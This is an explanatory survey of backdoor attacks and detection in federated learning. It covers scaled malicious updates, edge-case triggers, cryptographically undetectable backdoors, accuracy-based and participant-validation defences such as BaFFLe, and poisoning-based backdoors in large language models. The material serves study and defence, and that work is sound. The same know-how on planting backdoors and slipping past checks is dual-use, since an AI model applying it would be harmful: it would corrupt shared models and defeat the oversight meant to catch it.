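# Detecting malicious models in federated learning: testing what a model does, inspecting how it computes, and what inspection costs in privacy

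## Federated learning, backdoors and the two ways to check a model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server sends the model to the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only the changes to the model, which the server combines into a new version. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 with phones in mind. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri". The method also suits hospitals, since privacy concerns often keep them from pooling patients' images.

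The server sees neither the data nor the training, so it has to take each contribution largely on trust. A dishonest participant can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and behave normally on all others. A defender can look for a backdoor by running the model on data and checking its predictions, or by inspecting its weights, weight changes or internal activity. A backdoored model does well on ordinary data, so good predictions are weak evidence that a model is clean. Inspecting one participant's contribution closely can expose the private data that federated learning is meant to protect.

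### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent and colleagues describe a typical one in five steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. These participants download the current shared model, the global model.
3. Each of them trains it further on its own data, which gives a local model.
4. Each sends back its update, the difference between its local model and the global model it started from.
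5. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

Federated learning on phones draws on a pool of one million to ten billion devices. Between 50 and 5,000 of them take part in each round, and a model needs roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the participants are organisations, there may be only two to a hundred of them. A single dishonest participant could therefore matter much more among five hospitals than among millions of phones.

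Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the first study of backdoors in this setting, write the averaging step as

G' = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

Here G is the current global model, represented as the full list of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. G' is the next global model. L_i is the local model of participant i, so L_i − G is that participant's update. The sum Σ runs over the m participants that the server picked for this round, while n counts all participants. The global learning rate, η (eta), controls how much the global model changes in one round. If η = n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m and the new global model is the average of the local ones.

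Suppose there are 100 participants, the server picks 10, and η is 10. If one participant's update raises a certain weight by 0.2 and the other nine don't change it, that weight rises by 0.02 in the global model. Averaging dilutes each participant's contribution, honest or not, although an attacker has ways to make a backdoor survive it.

The original method gave more weight to participants with more data. Security research usually drops this weighting because the server cannot verify how much data a participant holds, so a dishonest one could gain influence by exaggerating. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a suite for testing attacks and defences under common conditions, gives every local model equal weight for this reason.

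Participants can also keep updating the model throughout its deployment, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, so an attacker who misses one round can wait for another.

### Why honest participants send such different models

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), as if every participant had drawn its examples at random from one common pool. In federated learning the data are almost always non-IID, and Avent and colleagues list several ways they can differ between participants. The mix of labels can differ, since photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos. The same label can look different, as parked cars do where snow covers them in winter. The same input can call for different answers, since people finish the same sentence in different ways. Some participants also have far more data than others.

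A local model reflects these peculiarities. If a participant's photographs are nearly all of dogs and ships, their model will predict those classes too often and become less accurate on the others. Averaging the participants' models evens out these biases, but a single local model can look very odd.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how unusual honest participants' models can be, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with a global model that classified 91% of test images correctly and ran 100 more training rounds. Of 100 honest participants, 28 submitted a local model with 10% accuracy at least once, no better than random guessing. They also report that participants' updates are almost orthogonal to one another, meaning that each changes the weights in a different, largely unrelated direction. An unusual direction is therefore not evidence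 of an attack.

Uneven data across participants are a large part of why detection is hard. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* that uneven data widen the differences between honest participants, making a malicious model harder to tell from an honest but biased one. Rejecting every unusual model would also exclude participants with unusual data, who are often the ones whose contributions the shared model most needs.

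Most experiments have to simulate uneven data. Researchers typically split an existing dataset among participants at random, using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α. A smaller α makes each participant's mix of classes more lopsided. Dao and colleagues found α values from 0.2 to 0.9 in published work, which makes results hard to compare. Some datasets are naturally uneven, such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters already divided among 3,550 writers. Simulated splits mostly vary only the mix of labels, so they leave out other differences, such as snow-covered cars.

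### What a backdoor is

Suppose a model sorts photographs into classes. An attacker wants it to classify every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and all other pictures as before. The stripe is the trigger, meaning the feature that sets off the backdoor. The target is the class "bird".

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, a defence that comes up again later, define the attacker's aim exactly. Let I be the set of inputs that carry the trigger and T the target. Let G' be the global model that a round would have produced without the attack, B the backdoored model that it produces instead, and f(x, B) the prediction of model B for an input x. Then the attacker wants:

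- f(x, B) = T for every x in I;
- f(x, B) = f(x, G') for every x outside I.

Under the second condition, the backdoored model must make the same predictions as the clean model on inputs without the trigger, including the same mistakes. If an attacker fully met this condition, comparing predictions on those inputs could not reveal the backdoor. Defences that rely on such comparisons work only if real backdoors slightly disturb those predictions.

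A racing stripe is a semantic trigger, a feature that occurs in the scene itself. An honest user who photographs a striped car sets off the backdoor unknowingly, without anyone altering the picture. Other backdoors respond to an artificial pattern, such as a small patch of pixels, which the attacker must add to each image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors stronger. The attacker can still control who triggers the backdoor by choosing a feature that nobody else is likely to have, such as a special hat.

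Backdoors are one kind of poisoning attack, in which a participant corrupts training. Untargeted attacks, another kind, aim only to make the model worse or stop it from converging. They are easier to notice because they lower accuracy, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave accuracy unchanged. Avent and colleagues place the two on a continuum, since an attack that ruins the model for all but a few participants has features of both, and a backdoor whose trigger appeared in every test image would look just like an untargeted attack.

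Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a clean model gets them wrong. A backdoor attack changes the model instead. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain roadside advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples, but a semantic backdoor makes every car that runs the model misread the unaltered billboards.

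### Two kinds of accuracy

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger inputs on which it gives the attacker's target:

backdoor accuracy = (number of inputs in I that the model assigns to T) / (number of inputs in I)

If a model classifies 9,100 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, its main-task accuracy is 91%. If it classifies 180 of 200 striped cars as birds, its backdoor accuracy is 90%. Many papers call backdoor accuracy the "attack success rate". It can be above zero even for a clean model, which may mistake a few striped cars for birds.

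The attacker wants both numbers to be high, but the defender can measure only the first. Computing backdoor accuracy requires a set of trigger inputs and the target, and *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) states that only the attacker has these. A defender could guess at triggers, but almost any feature of a picture might be one. Researchers can report backdoor accuracy in published experiments because they planted the backdoors themselves. They can use it to score a defence afterwards, but no defence can use it while running.

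### Effect validation and process analysis

How a defender can check a model depends on what the defender can see. In effect validation, the defender judges a model by its predictions on data. This requires suitable data and the ability to run the model, but not access to its internals. Process analysis does require that access, because the defender judges the model by its weights, its update, or the activity of its internal layers, which are the successive stages through which a neural network turns an input into a prediction.

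Both ideas are almost as old as the attack. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, proposed one check of each kind, neither of which is part of standard federated learning. In the first, the server adds one participant's update to the global model and measures accuracy on a validation set (labelled data kept aside for testing). It does the same with everyone else's updates combined, and can flag the single update if it does much worse. In the second, the server computes the distance between the update and each of the others, then checks whether the range of those distances is out of line with the ranges for the other updates.

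Each check needs a threshold, which is difficult to set when participants' data differ. A lenient accuracy threshold lets bad updates through, but a strict one flags honest participants whose data are unusual.

Methods in both families can use data. Rieger and colleagues feed ordinary data through each local model and read the outputs of its hidden layers, the ones before the final prediction. This is process analysis, even though it needs data as an accuracy test does. The method of Zhang and colleagues is harder to classify. For each local model, they collect the outputs for a few samples of every class and record how similar the outputs are for each pair of samples. They then compare these similarity tables across participants and remove the outliers. The method uses only final outputs, so it counts as effect validation here, but searching for outliers among participants is more typical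 of process analysis.

These two names are not standard. Zhang and colleagues contrast "parameter inspection" with validation, which is nearly the same division. *FLShield* (2023) presents a "validation based" defence. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) divides defences into three classes. Performance-based defences rely on a validation dataset, while distance-based and statistics-based defences work on the updates.

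Other common ways of grouping defences do not match this division. Rieger and colleagues separate defences that detect and filter out bad models from those that only limit their influence, for instance by capping the size of every update. A cap acts on individual updates but does not judge whether any participant is malicious, so it is not really a check. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by when they act. The server can remove suspicious updates before aggregation, replace the average with something less sensitive to extremes, such as a median, during aggregation, or try to repair the global model afterwards. Dao and colleagues add defences that run on the participants' own devices. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups defences by approach into outlier detection, robust aggregation and removal.

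Timing matters to anyone building a system, but it is a poor guide to privacy. A server that tests a local model's accuracy and one that studies its weights both act before aggregation. What a check reveals about participants depends more on what the defender reads and whose model it comes from.

### What secure aggregation hides

A model update carries traces of the data used to compute it, and an outsider can sometimes reconstruct training examples from it, so keeping the data local does not make them fully private. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. If three participants change a weight by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the server sees only the total, 0.6, which three updates of 0.2 would also produce.

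The averaging formula needs only the sum, so training works as before, but detection can no longer rely on individual updates. Andreina and colleagues describe this as a loss of accountability, because nobody can hold a participant responsible for an update that nobody can see. Their own defence works without individual updates by testing only the global model's predictions, which secure aggregation does not hide. It can reject a bad round but cannot identify the participant responsible.

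| What the defender reads | Family | Does it need data? | Does it work if the server sees only the sum? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the global model | Effect validation | Yes | Yes | Andreina and colleagues |
| Predictions of each local model | Effect validation | Yes | No | Accuracy check of Bhagoji and colleagues |
| Each participant's weights or update | Process analysis | No | No | Distance check of Bhagoji and colleagues |
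| Layer outputs of each local model | Process analysis | Yes | No | Rieger and colleagues |

So effect validation is not always the private option, because it avoids examining individual models only when it tests the global model alone. The "No" entries also assume that the server inspects the models directly. Rieger and colleagues instead move the inspection into enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read, and other designs use cryptography to check updates without revealing them.

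### Who might be dishonest

Every defence assumes a threat model, which states who may cheat and what they can do. All of these threat models include an attacker who controls the data, training and final weights of one or more participants, but not the server's averaging or anyone else's training. Dishonest participants may work together. Most defences assume that they are a minority. Andreina and colleagues require that fewer than half of the participants in each round be dishonest, and Rieger and colleagues require this both in each round and among all participants. Without some such limit, comparing participants with one another would not work, because the attacker's models would be the normal ones.

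Papers disagree more about the server. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, observe that most researchers trust it, although it may be curious or an attacker may hijack it. A curious server, usually called "honest but curious", follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious one also interferes with training. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list inspecting local updates among the things a hostile server can do when there is no secure aggregation, while other papers present the same inspection as a defence.

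Dao and colleagues adopt the common assumption of a trustworthy server that sees every update unencrypted. Process analysis then doesn't reduce privacy, because only the server, which everybody trusts, inspects the updates. Rieger and colleagues assume both that some participants plant backdoors and that a privacy attacker controls the server and some of the participants. This problem is much harder and arguably more realistic, since participants who fully trusted the server would have less reason to keep their data from it.

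Researchers also disagree about whether the server may hold clean data. Zhang and colleagues give it a small test set. Fenaux and colleagues do too, using 2,000 images (4% of the training data) in one experiment, and suggest that the data could come from a trusted participant, public sources or volunteers. Dao and colleagues reject this because they think it defeats the purpose of federated learning. Much of effect validation depends on the answer, because a server without data cannot test models itself and must ask the participants to do it, including the dishonest ones.

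The last assumption is about what the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues test against an attacker who does not know how the server combines the updates. Rieger and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and shapes the malicious model to get past it. Fenaux and colleagues go further and let the attacker see all the honest updates before submitting its own. Few real attackers would have that much information, but a defence that withstands this one should withstand weaker ones too. A defence tested only against a weaker attacker may fail against a stronger one, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker was used in the test.

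## Why a malicious model passes an accuracy test

The simplest way to check a model is to measure its accuracy on test data, but a backdoored model can pass this test easily. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker trains the malicious model for the ordinary task and the backdoor together, so it does well on both.
2. Only the attacker knows the trigger.
3. Ordinary test data contain few trigger inputs, or none.
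4. The errors that the backdoor causes on those data lower measured accuracy by less than it normally varies between honest models.

If all four premises hold, a clean model and a backdoored one get nearly the same accuracy score. Each premise can fail, and accuracy tests become useful when one does.

### Learning two tasks at once

Bagdasaryan and colleagues train the malicious model on a mixture of ordinary pictures with correct labels, which preserve main-task accuracy, and trigger pictures with the attacker's label, which teach the backdoor. For example, the trigger pictures can be striped cars labeled as birds. Striped cars are such a small share of all pictures that learning this wrong label barely interferes with anything else the model has to learn.

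They also suspect that the size of modern networks helps the attacker. A large network can learn more than its main task, and the usual measures of quality do not cover the rest. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested this by planting the same backdoors in narrower and wider versions of an image classifier and a text classifier. The wider versions learned the backdoors more easily. A defender could choose a smaller model, but the smaller models did worse on the main task.

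Under certain conditions the two tasks do not conflict at all, as Wang and colleagues prove for fully connected networks. Consider one layer of such a network. Let x be the layer's input for an ordinary example and z its input for a trigger example. The attacker looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights such that:

- Δx = 0 for every ordinary example;
- Δz is the shift in the layer's output that produces the target, for every trigger example.

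The first condition leaves the predictions on the ordinary examples unchanged. The theorem gets the shifts required by the second condition from adversarial examples. If changing each trigger input by at most ε would make the clean model predict the target, the attacker can get the same prediction by changing the weights instead of the inputs.

Both conditions are linear equations. They have a solution if the layer's inputs for all the examples are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A weight change no larger than ε√k/ρ is then enough, where k is the number of trigger examples and ρ shrinks as the layer's inputs get closer to linearly dependent. So a model that adversarial examples fool easily needs only a small change to its weights.

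Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a layer that takes in d numbers can have at most d linearly independent inputs. Covering the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require a layer that takes in at least 50,000 numbers. The theorem also guarantees unchanged predictions only on the examples in the equations, so predictions on new test images could still change. Experiments provide better evidence that realistic networks can learn both tasks.

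### What one malicious submission can do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the founding experiment on CIFAR-10. They simulated 100 participants, and the server picked 10 at random in each round. The attacker controlled one participant, which submitted a malicious model in a single round. Only this participant had training pictures with the trigger, which was a green car, a car with a racing stripe, or a car in front of a vertically striped wall.

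Because averaging dilutes any single update, the attacker scales up the malicious one before submitting it, so that roughly the intended change remains after averaging.

Backdoor accuracy in the global model rose to almost 100% immediately after the attack, then gradually declined over the following rounds. The attack did not affect main-task accuracy. When the attacker poisoned the training data without scaling the update, a single submission failed to plant the backdoor.

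The figure of almost 100% comes from only three pictures per trigger. The researchers held these back from the attacker's training and tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. This is good evidence that the backdoor works on very similar pictures, but weaker evidence that it works on green cars in general.

The other experiment used a model that predicts the next word in a sentence. The participants were 83,293 Reddit users, each with their own posts, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Controlling 8 participants, about 0.01% of the total, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The attacker could expect the server to pick one of those 8 only about once in the 100 rounds (100 × 100 × 8/83,293 ≈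 0.96).

The word predictor could hold several backdoors at once. After a single submission containing ten backdoors, the global model reached at least 90% backdoor accuracy on each, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

The backdoor triggered by striped walls lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars, and backdoors triggered by unusual sentences lasted longer than those triggered by common ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the less durable triggers are more similar to honest participants' data, so training on that data overwrites those backdoors. If they are right, a test set is least likely to contain the triggers of the longest-lasting backdoors.

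### How little a trigger changes measured accuracy

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues count 30 green cars among them. A test set of 10,000 images should contain about 5. If the backdoored model gets all 5 wrong and the clean model gets them all right, the backdoor lowers accuracy by 5/10,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Only 21 cars have racing stripes and only 12 have striped walls behind them, so those backdoors would lower it by about 0.035 and 0.02 points.

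Even honest models vary by more than this. Suppose that two successive honest global models differ in correctness on 4% of the test images. On each of these 400 images, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally good overall, which one is right on a given image is like a coin toss, and 400 tosses typically deviate from an even split by enough to make a difference of √400 = 20 between the two counts. The standard error of the accuracy difference is therefore 20/10,000, or 0.2 points. In general it is roughly

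√(d/N)

where d is the share of images on which the models differ in correctness and N is the number of test images. The green-car backdoor costs a quarter of one standard error. The 4% is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it closely. With 1% the standard error would be 0.1 points, still twice the cost of the backdoor.

A defender learns little from a passed test. Suppose the server rejects a new global model if its accuracy is more than 0.4 points (two standard errors) below the previous one's. If honest training leaves the true accuracy unchanged, a clean model passes about 97.7% of the time, and one with the green-car backdoor passes about 96.0% of the time. If one in ten of the models tested has the backdoor, so do about 9.8% of those that pass. A failed test isn't very informative either, since only about 16% of the rejected models would have the backdoor.

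More test data would help, but the test set would need 640,000 images for a loss of 0.05 points to equal two standard errors, which is more than ten times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. Measuring accuracy on cars alone is more promising. Five green cars are 0.5% of the 1,000 cars in the test set, and the standard error for cars alone is about 0.6 points, so the loss is nearly one standard error instead of a quarter of one.

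A larger share of trigger inputs can also make the loss of accuracy easier to detect. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (Liu, Yi and Chen, 2020) studied a related setting in which participants hold different information about the same examples. In one dataset, 102 of 40,000 test examples carried the trigger, so the backdoor could reduce accuracy by up to 0.26 points. If the models differed on 4% of examples, the standard error would be only 0.1 points, and a loss of that size might stand out. Yet the paper found no obvious gap in accuracy between normal and backdoored training, and concluded that a validation set would hardly reveal the backdoor. The standard error accounts only for chance in which examples are in the test set, and not for real changes in accuracy from one round to the next.

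All of these difficulties arise because the defender doesn't know the trigger. A defender who knew to test green cars would need no statistics, because a model that calls five out of five of them birds is suspicious. Honest participants may have pictures of green cars, but they have no reason to test them separately. Some tools try to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that one of the best known, Neural Cleanse, works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of classes, so it wouldn't find a trigger such as a striped wall or a sentence.

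### Why a stricter threshold rejects honest participants

A server that sees individual local models might detect a malicious one more easily than a server that sees only the global model. Scaling up a malicious update can reduce a local model's accuracy on the main task, so rejecting inaccurate local models seems reasonable.

However, honest local models can also be very inaccurate. If a participant has data on only dogs and ships, and its model recognises only those two classes, the model's accuracy is 20% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A threshold of 50% would reject this honest model and accept a backdoored one with 90% accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 15% would accept the honest model, but also almost any malicious one.

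The same problem arises with the 28 honest CIFAR-10 participants whose local models were sometimes no better than random guessing. None of them submitted such a model every time, so the server could not have solved the problem by permanently excluding a few unreliable participants. More participants had such models when the data was more uneven. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that excluding all these contributions would have produced an inaccurate global model.

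Accuracy checks were more likely to detect a malicious model for word prediction, because honest models were more alike on that task. But an attacker who controlled five participants in a round could divide the malicious update among them. Each submission then needed less scaling and had normal main-task accuracy, yet the global model's backdoor accuracy was still high.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

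The green-car calculation assumes that the test set contains at least a few trigger inputs. Wang and colleagues studied the case where it contains none. Their "edge-case" backdoors use inputs that a clean model would normally classify correctly but that are unlikely to appear in training or test data. Formally, every trigger input has a probability of at most p under the data distribution, where p is small but greater than zero. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with zero probability because those are easier to recognise as foreign.

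In the researchers' main example, the attacker wants the model to label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". CIFAR-10 has many planes but none of Southwest's, so the researchers collected 245 photographs from the web. A model can misclassify every Southwest plane without losing accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, however many images it contains. The researchers also used similar backdoors designed to make models read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones and classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

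The experiments covered five tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 participants. The backdoors worked when 0.5 to 1% of participants were malicious. Even data poisoning without direct manipulation of the weights could work if the trigger was rare enough, because few honest participants had data that contradicted it.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the rare inputs, correctly labeled. The attack weakened as the honest participants' share of these inputs grew, although it was still fairly strong when they had half. The trigger's rarity therefore matters more than its secrecy, because if enough honest participants have the trigger inputs and label them correctly, their training counteracts the backdoor even if they don't know it exists.

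A model can score well on average and still fail almost everyone in a small group. Backdoors triggered by rare inputs may affect few people but can harm them badly. In one of the tests, a backdoor made a classifier mislabel people in traditional Cretan costume.

Excluding unusual contributions from the model can hurt the same groups. In another experiment, an honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline missing from CIFAR-10. A defence that accepts only the local model closest to the others stopped the attacker but also excluded this participant, and the global model then did badly on WOW planes. That defence compares weights, but an accuracy threshold creates a similar conflict whenever unusual data lower a participant's score.

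Suppose a defender has a neural network f and a function g that gives the right output for every possible input. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether f and g agree on every input is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check. A defender might also detect a backdoor without proving that the rest of the model is free of errors.

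The other result concerns searches that follow a function's slope towards inputs where something goes wrong. If inputs are spread uniformly over a high-dimensional cube, one can construct functions that differ only in a tiny region and are flat elsewhere, so such a search has no slope to follow. For example, if an input consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, the inputs whose numbers average more than 0.75 make up less than one part in 10^166 of the cube. Random testing would almost certainly never reach them. Real photographs are far from uniformly spread, however, so the result shows that such backdoors can exist but not that typical ones are this well hidden.

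### What cryptography proves about hidden backdoors

These results don't show whether a better test could find the backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient test can find a backdoor.

A bank might pay an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has set aside, but this check can miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company keeps a secret key that lets it add a trigger to any application. The trigger is a small change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the model approve the loan.

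Their definition of "undetectable" compares two ways of producing a model. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from the attacker's training. Both are partly random because training uses random numbers. A test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

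is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. An efficient test would thus flag clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

This guarantee depends on what the defender can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes a defender with query access, who can only choose inputs and observe the outputs, from one with full access, who also sees every weight and the training data. Hiding a backdoor from a defender with full access is harder, since that defender can run the same queries and also inspect the model.

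If a tester can only query the model, the theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is a standard assumption in cryptography. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as the original model would.

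Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ. The backdoored model therefore matches the original on any test set the defender can put together. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help the defender make new ones.

Reading the weights may reveal that the model contains a signature check, though it doesn't help the defender find a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check from a defender with full access. Process analysis might therefore detect this backdoor, even though effect validation fails completely against it.

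Their theorem for full access covers a much narrower class of models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

Here ⟨g_i, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The weights g_i and offsets b_i are random, and training adjusts only the output weights w_i. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random but contain a hidden key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer.

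To tell these numbers from honestly generated random ones, a defender would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data. With the main construction, unlike the signature backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

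*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem's proof needs weights from a known random distribution, against which a defender could compare a suspicious model. A trained network of many layers has no such known distribution, so the proof does not carry over to it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that it remained an open question whether backdoors can be undetectable in general to a defender with full access to the model, and extends the approach to image classifiers with modern architectures. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also addresses deep networks whose weights the defender can read. Another construction works for arbitrary networks by turning them into scrambled programs, but the scrambling is still impractical.

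Goldwasser and colleagues proved both theorems for an attacker who controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model, not for a participant in federated training. In federated learning, a signature check would have to survive averaging with the other participants' updates. They show that signature backdoors can survive further training of the finished model, but this doesn't establish that they would survive averaging. The full-access construction depends on choosing the initial random weights, which the server normally sets in federated learning. The theorems therefore show that accuracy tests cannot catch every possible backdoor, but not that a federated participant could plant the backdoors they describe.

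In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) identifies a limit on what an attacker can hide. If information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, the attacker's training procedure also teaches a model to recognise the trigger. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

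This limit does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues because they enter through the weights or the random numbers. A federated participant can also manipulate weights directly. Even where the limit applies, the defender needs labelled examples of trigger inputs, which an ordinary test set lacks. Kaneko also separates reconstructing the rule from the easier task of detecting that a backdoor is present, and proves nothing about detection.

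### Where accuracy tests do work

Validation still catches some attacks, and published defences built on it have good reported results. We can tell from the argument above when to expect this.

Accuracy tests work well against attacks that affect many ordinary inputs. If a model misclassifies an entire class in a balanced ten-class test set, its accuracy falls by up to ten percentage points, fifty times the standard error in the CIFAR-10 example. Successful untargeted attacks always cause this kind of loss.

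Accuracy tests can also catch a backdoor that the attacker has trained badly. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a pixel-pattern backdoor with too few ordinary pictures, the model classified most inputs as birds, whether or not they had the pattern. Any reasonable test set would reveal that. An attacker could fix this by adding more ordinary pictures, so accuracy tests exclude careless attackers more reliably than skilled ones.

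Andreina and colleagues found in their own tests on CIFAR-10 that a newly planted backdoor tends to raise the error rate for one or a few classes, even on pictures without the trigger. Their defence checks each class for such increases. The green-car calculation counted only errors on trigger inputs, but if the backdoor also disturbs predictions for other cars, the defender has many more errors to notice.

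Early in training, honest updates change the global model so much from round to round that Andreina and colleagues expect false alarms, so they switch on their defence only later. The model tends to forget early backdoors quickly, which limits the danger of this delay. Backdoors last longest when attackers insert them into a nearly finished global model, but at that stage honest changes are also smallest and an unusual error is easiest to see.

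A skilled attacker will try to remove the side effects before submitting the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a careful attacker can make a malicious model perform as well on validation data as honest ones do. To do this reliably, the attacker needs data similar to the defender's. Such data are easy to get if everyone uses the same public test set, but much harder to get if the test data are spread across many participants and the attacker has seen only a small part of them.

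## Letting participants validate the model on their own data

Participants together hold far more labelled data than any server could collect, so some defences ask them to test the model as well as train it. This is the strongest form of effect validation, and it developed from simpler checks that a server runs on its own data.

### Rejecting updates that raise the error

A server with a labelled test set can measure how much each update harms the global model. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, describe an early rule of this kind from 2010, called Reject On Negative Impact. The server evaluates every update and drops those that substantially reduce the global model's accuracy. In 2020 Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed similar rules for federated learning, which drop the updates that most raise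 the error or the loss on a held-out set. The effect of update i on the error is

E(all updates) − E(all updates except i)

where E is the error rate of the combined model on the test set. If the error is 9.0% with a certain update and 8.7% without it, the update costs 0.3 percentage points.

The loss also depends on the model's confidence, so it can reveal damage that has not yet changed any prediction. For a single example, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the prediction is still correct, the error rate doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

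Both rules require the server to see individual updates and to hold labelled data that resemble the participants'. If the test set contains no kangaroos, an update that teaches the model about kangaroos shows no benefit and may even look harmful. Kim and colleagues say that Reject On Negative Impact has a relatively high rate of false alarms. Fang and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, and these rules are better suited to those than to backdoors.

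### How BaFFLe works

BaFFLe, the defence of Andreina and colleagues, needs no data at the server. Participants test each new global model and vote on whether to keep it:

1. The server combines the updates into a new global model and picks n participants at random as validators.
2. It sends them the new model and the last ℓ + 1 global models that it accepted. The number ℓ is called the look-back window.
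3. Each validator runs all these models on its own data and counts the errors for each class.
4. It calculates how the errors changed from each model to the next.
5. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, it votes to reject the new model.
6. If at least q validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

The participants who will train next can validate the model before they start, which saves a round of messages.

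In step 3, a validator with data D calculates two numbers for each class y and each model f:

- source error s(f, y): the share of examples in D that belong to class y and that f gets wrong;
- target error t(f, y): the share of examples in D that f wrongly assigns to class y.

When model f' replaces model f, the changes in source and target error for class y are s(f, y) − s(f', y) and t(f, y) − t(f', y), so a rise in error gives a negative change. Suppose a validator has 500 pictures. The old model gets 4 of the cars wrong and mistakes 5 other pictures for birds, while the new one gets 10 cars wrong and mistakes 12 pictures for birds. The source error for cars rises from 0.8% to 2.0%, a change of −1.2 points, and the target error for birds rises from 1.0% to 2.4%, a change of −1.4 points. With ten classes there are twenty such changes, which form a point in a twenty-dimensional space.

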